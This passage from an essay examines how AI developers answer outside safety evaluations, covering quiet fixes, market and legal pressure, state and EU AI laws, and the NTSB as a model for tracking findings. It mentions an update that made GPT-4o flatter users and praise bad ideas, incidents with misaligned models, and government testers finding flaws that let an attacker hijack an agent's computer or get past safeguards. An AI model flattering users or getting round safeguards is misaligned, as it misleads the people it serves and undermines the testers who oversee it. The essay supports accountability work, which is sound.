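
### Fixes that nobody announces

The 86% figure measures missing public evidence, not how often companies ignore a finding. The study concludes only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses. A developer may fix a fault quietly because an announcement would alert attackers or help someone who is suing it. A general improvement in its next model may also remove the fault without anyone connecting the change to the original report.

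Some evaluators' work leaves little public trace. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes giving developers feedback and acting as their "constructive partner". Developers could record the results in system cards, but these mostly cover the companies' own tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal.

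Developers have credited outsiders with some fixes. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the US government's AI testing centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent. Used together, the flaws could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one working day. The same month, Anthropic reported that American and British government testers had found a way past its safeguards that worked on many kinds of request, and that it had redesigned part of the safeguards in response. In both cases the testers reported a precise fault that the company could reproduce and repair without giving up a product.

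If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 findings with no documented response, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%, but nobody knows how many they fixed. Researchers can also disagree about whether a risk is significant or a response proportionate. Casper has argued for giving auditors more access, so he isn't neutral about whether the present system works. Still, 65 of the 154 judgements would have to be overturned to bring the undocumented share below half. Findings from August 2026 are a weaker test, because companies had less than four months to respond before the study came out.

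The count could also be too generous to developers. A company can document a new safeguard that doesn't work, and outsiders will find out only if somebody repeats the test.

### Embarrassment, customers and investors

Public embarrassment can make organisations act quickly. Sakana admitted its timing error almost at once, LAION took its datasets offline, and OpenAI stopped threatening to take equity from former staff who criticised it. In each case the evidence was easy to understand, and the organisation could act without giving up a product it sold.

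Embarrassment is less likely to change what developers do when the change is expensive or rivals behave the same way. After *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Chatbot Arena's operators agreed to label some scores as provisional, but not to publish every private score. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported that an outside review had found the leading AI companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols. A company that drops a commitment looks no worse than its competitors if they have dropped it too.

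Customers can force a change when they see a fault themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users began posting examples of it flattering them and praising bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The users needed no special access, and many could switch to another chatbot.

Investors reacted even faster to a mistake by Google. In February 2023 an advertisement for its chatbot Bard included a false statement about the James Webb Space Telescope. After Reuters reported the error, the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Some of that fall probably reflected fear of competition from Microsoft, which had just announced a rival product. Investors care about faults that threaten sales, which include only some safety problems.

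Serious incidents may influence companies more than evaluation reports do. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after a wave of incidents involving misaligned models. It is unclear how much outside scrutiny contributed, since the companies had their own reasons to be alarmed. Cotra, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, also warns that companies rarely make structured safety claims that anyone can clearly confirm or refute. A company can more easily dismiss a finding if it never said what result would change its plans.

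### Boards, courts and regulators

A board can order changes or dismiss the chief executive, but it may not be able to keep its decision from being reversed. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. So evaluators who want their most serious findings to go to a board are relying on directors who may need the support of staff and investors to act.

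A lawsuit can cost a developer much more. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors who had sued it over pirated books, and to destroy the pirated files. The authors had an existing law to rely on, identifiable victims, and a judge who could make the company produce evidence. A researcher who finds that a model might help someone build a weapon has none of these until somebody is hurt.

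Regulators have got companies to change products when they could stop the companies from selling them. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for people who did not want it to train on their data. The authority had listed its demands and could keep the service closed until OpenAI met them.

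### Which duties are in force

On 6 December 2026, European and Californian duties were in force, while those in New York and Illinois had yet to begin.

| Measure | Status | Outside evaluation or disclosure | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026; the code is voluntary | Companies that sign the code's safety chapter use independent evaluators | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
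| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework, reports on new models and incident reports; no compulsory audit | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Safety disclosures and incident reports within 72 hours; no compulsory audit | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Annual audit by an independent third party | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |
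| White House accord | Voluntary | External auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | None |

The European code is the only one of the first four that already calls for outside evaluation. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that its signatories promise to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their most capable models. A company is excused if, for example, it searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. They also point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. The European Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act but not for breaking the code alone, and a company that hasn't signed can try to show compliance in some other way.

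California's law mainly requires disclosure from developers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to gather evidence for future policy. The law lets companies design their own precautions and gives government bodies some power to verify what the companies say. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think California still needs more capacity for evaluation and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

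*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois was the first state to require independent audits. The requirement applies to developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The duty to have a safety framework also doesn't take effect until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so the first compulsory audit is more than a year away.

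Even then, the auditor's job will be narrow. The law requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which include a safety framework that the developer writes itself. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its framework even if the framework set a dangerously high threshold for action. The audit would catch a company that ignored its own rules, but it might not address the hazards that Casper and colleagues counted.

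The industry group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, the Daily Herald reported. The objection has some force, since Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, found no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors given a million documents would be no better off than auditors given none, because they mainly need access to people. The lack of a standard is a reason to write one before 2028, but it doesn't justify letting a company keep judging its own compliance until then.

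The American fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 18 hours. In the earlier calculation, deterring a lie worth $10 million required a penalty of at least $11 million, even when outsiders were likely to detect it, so a single Illinois fine would not be enough without lost sales or other costs. The European limit is much higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

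State AI laws may not survive in their present form. *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* reports that President Trump signed an order in December 2025 creating a task force to sue states over these laws, and the draft Senate bill would override them. Federal measures depend on companies' consent. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that a June 2026 order asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release.

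The White House accord is also voluntary, but it now has deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are supposed to have minimum standards for technical safety controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring auditors by signing a contract with one who reports a year later.

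### How aviation follows up its findings

Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. Aviation is a useful example because its accident investigators, like AI evaluators, usually can't order anyone to change anything. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, while a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), makes the rules. The process works like this:

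1. An airline must notify the NTSB of an accident immediately and preserve the wreckage and flight recorders. The NTSB decides what to investigate and can demand evidence by subpoena.
2. The NTSB publishes much of the evidence, along with a report on the probable cause.
3. It sends numbered recommendations to whoever can act on them, such as the FAA, an airline or a manufacturer.
4. If a recommendation goes to the FAA, the law requires a written reply within 90 days. The reply must say whether the government will adopt the recommendation fully, partly or not at all, and give reasons for any refusal.
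5. The NTSB judges whether the reply is acceptable and records its verdict in a public database. A recommendation can stay open for years.

In July 1996 a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800, killing all 230 people on board. That December the NTSB recommended making the vapour in aircraft fuel tanks less flammable. The FAA did not issue a rule requiring this until July 2008, almost 12 years later. Public tracking of the recommendation did not make the FAA act quickly, but it let anyone see that the FAA had not yet done what the NTSB asked.

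The NTSB says that recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 14% of significant AI findings that had a documented response, because an NTSB recommendation asks a named body for a particular action, while an AI finding may only describe a problem. The NTSB can also count a recommendation as a success decades after making it. But the AI figure would be easier to interpret if companies had to answer each finding, because readers could then distinguish a refusal from a quiet fix.

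AI oversight lacks most of this process. METR could investigate OpenAI's agents only because OpenAI invited it, and only within dates OpenAI set. No public database numbers every serious finding and records the developer's answer, and no law sets a deadline for that answer. American AI evaluators also have no federal equivalent of the FAA, which can turn an aviation recommendation into a binding rule.

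Some proposals would fill part of this gap. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report regularly on their progress with evaluators' recommendations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that a company also document what it changed and why, and that the verifier then retest the system to check that the correction worked and caused no new faults. If such retests had been routine and public, Casper and colleagues could not have counted a fix as proven on the company's word alone.

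AI would need shorter deadlines than aviation. An aircraft design may stay in service for decades, so a recommendation can still save lives 12 years later. AI developers often replace their leading models within months, so a company that took the full 90 days to answer might be replying about a model it was about to withdraw.
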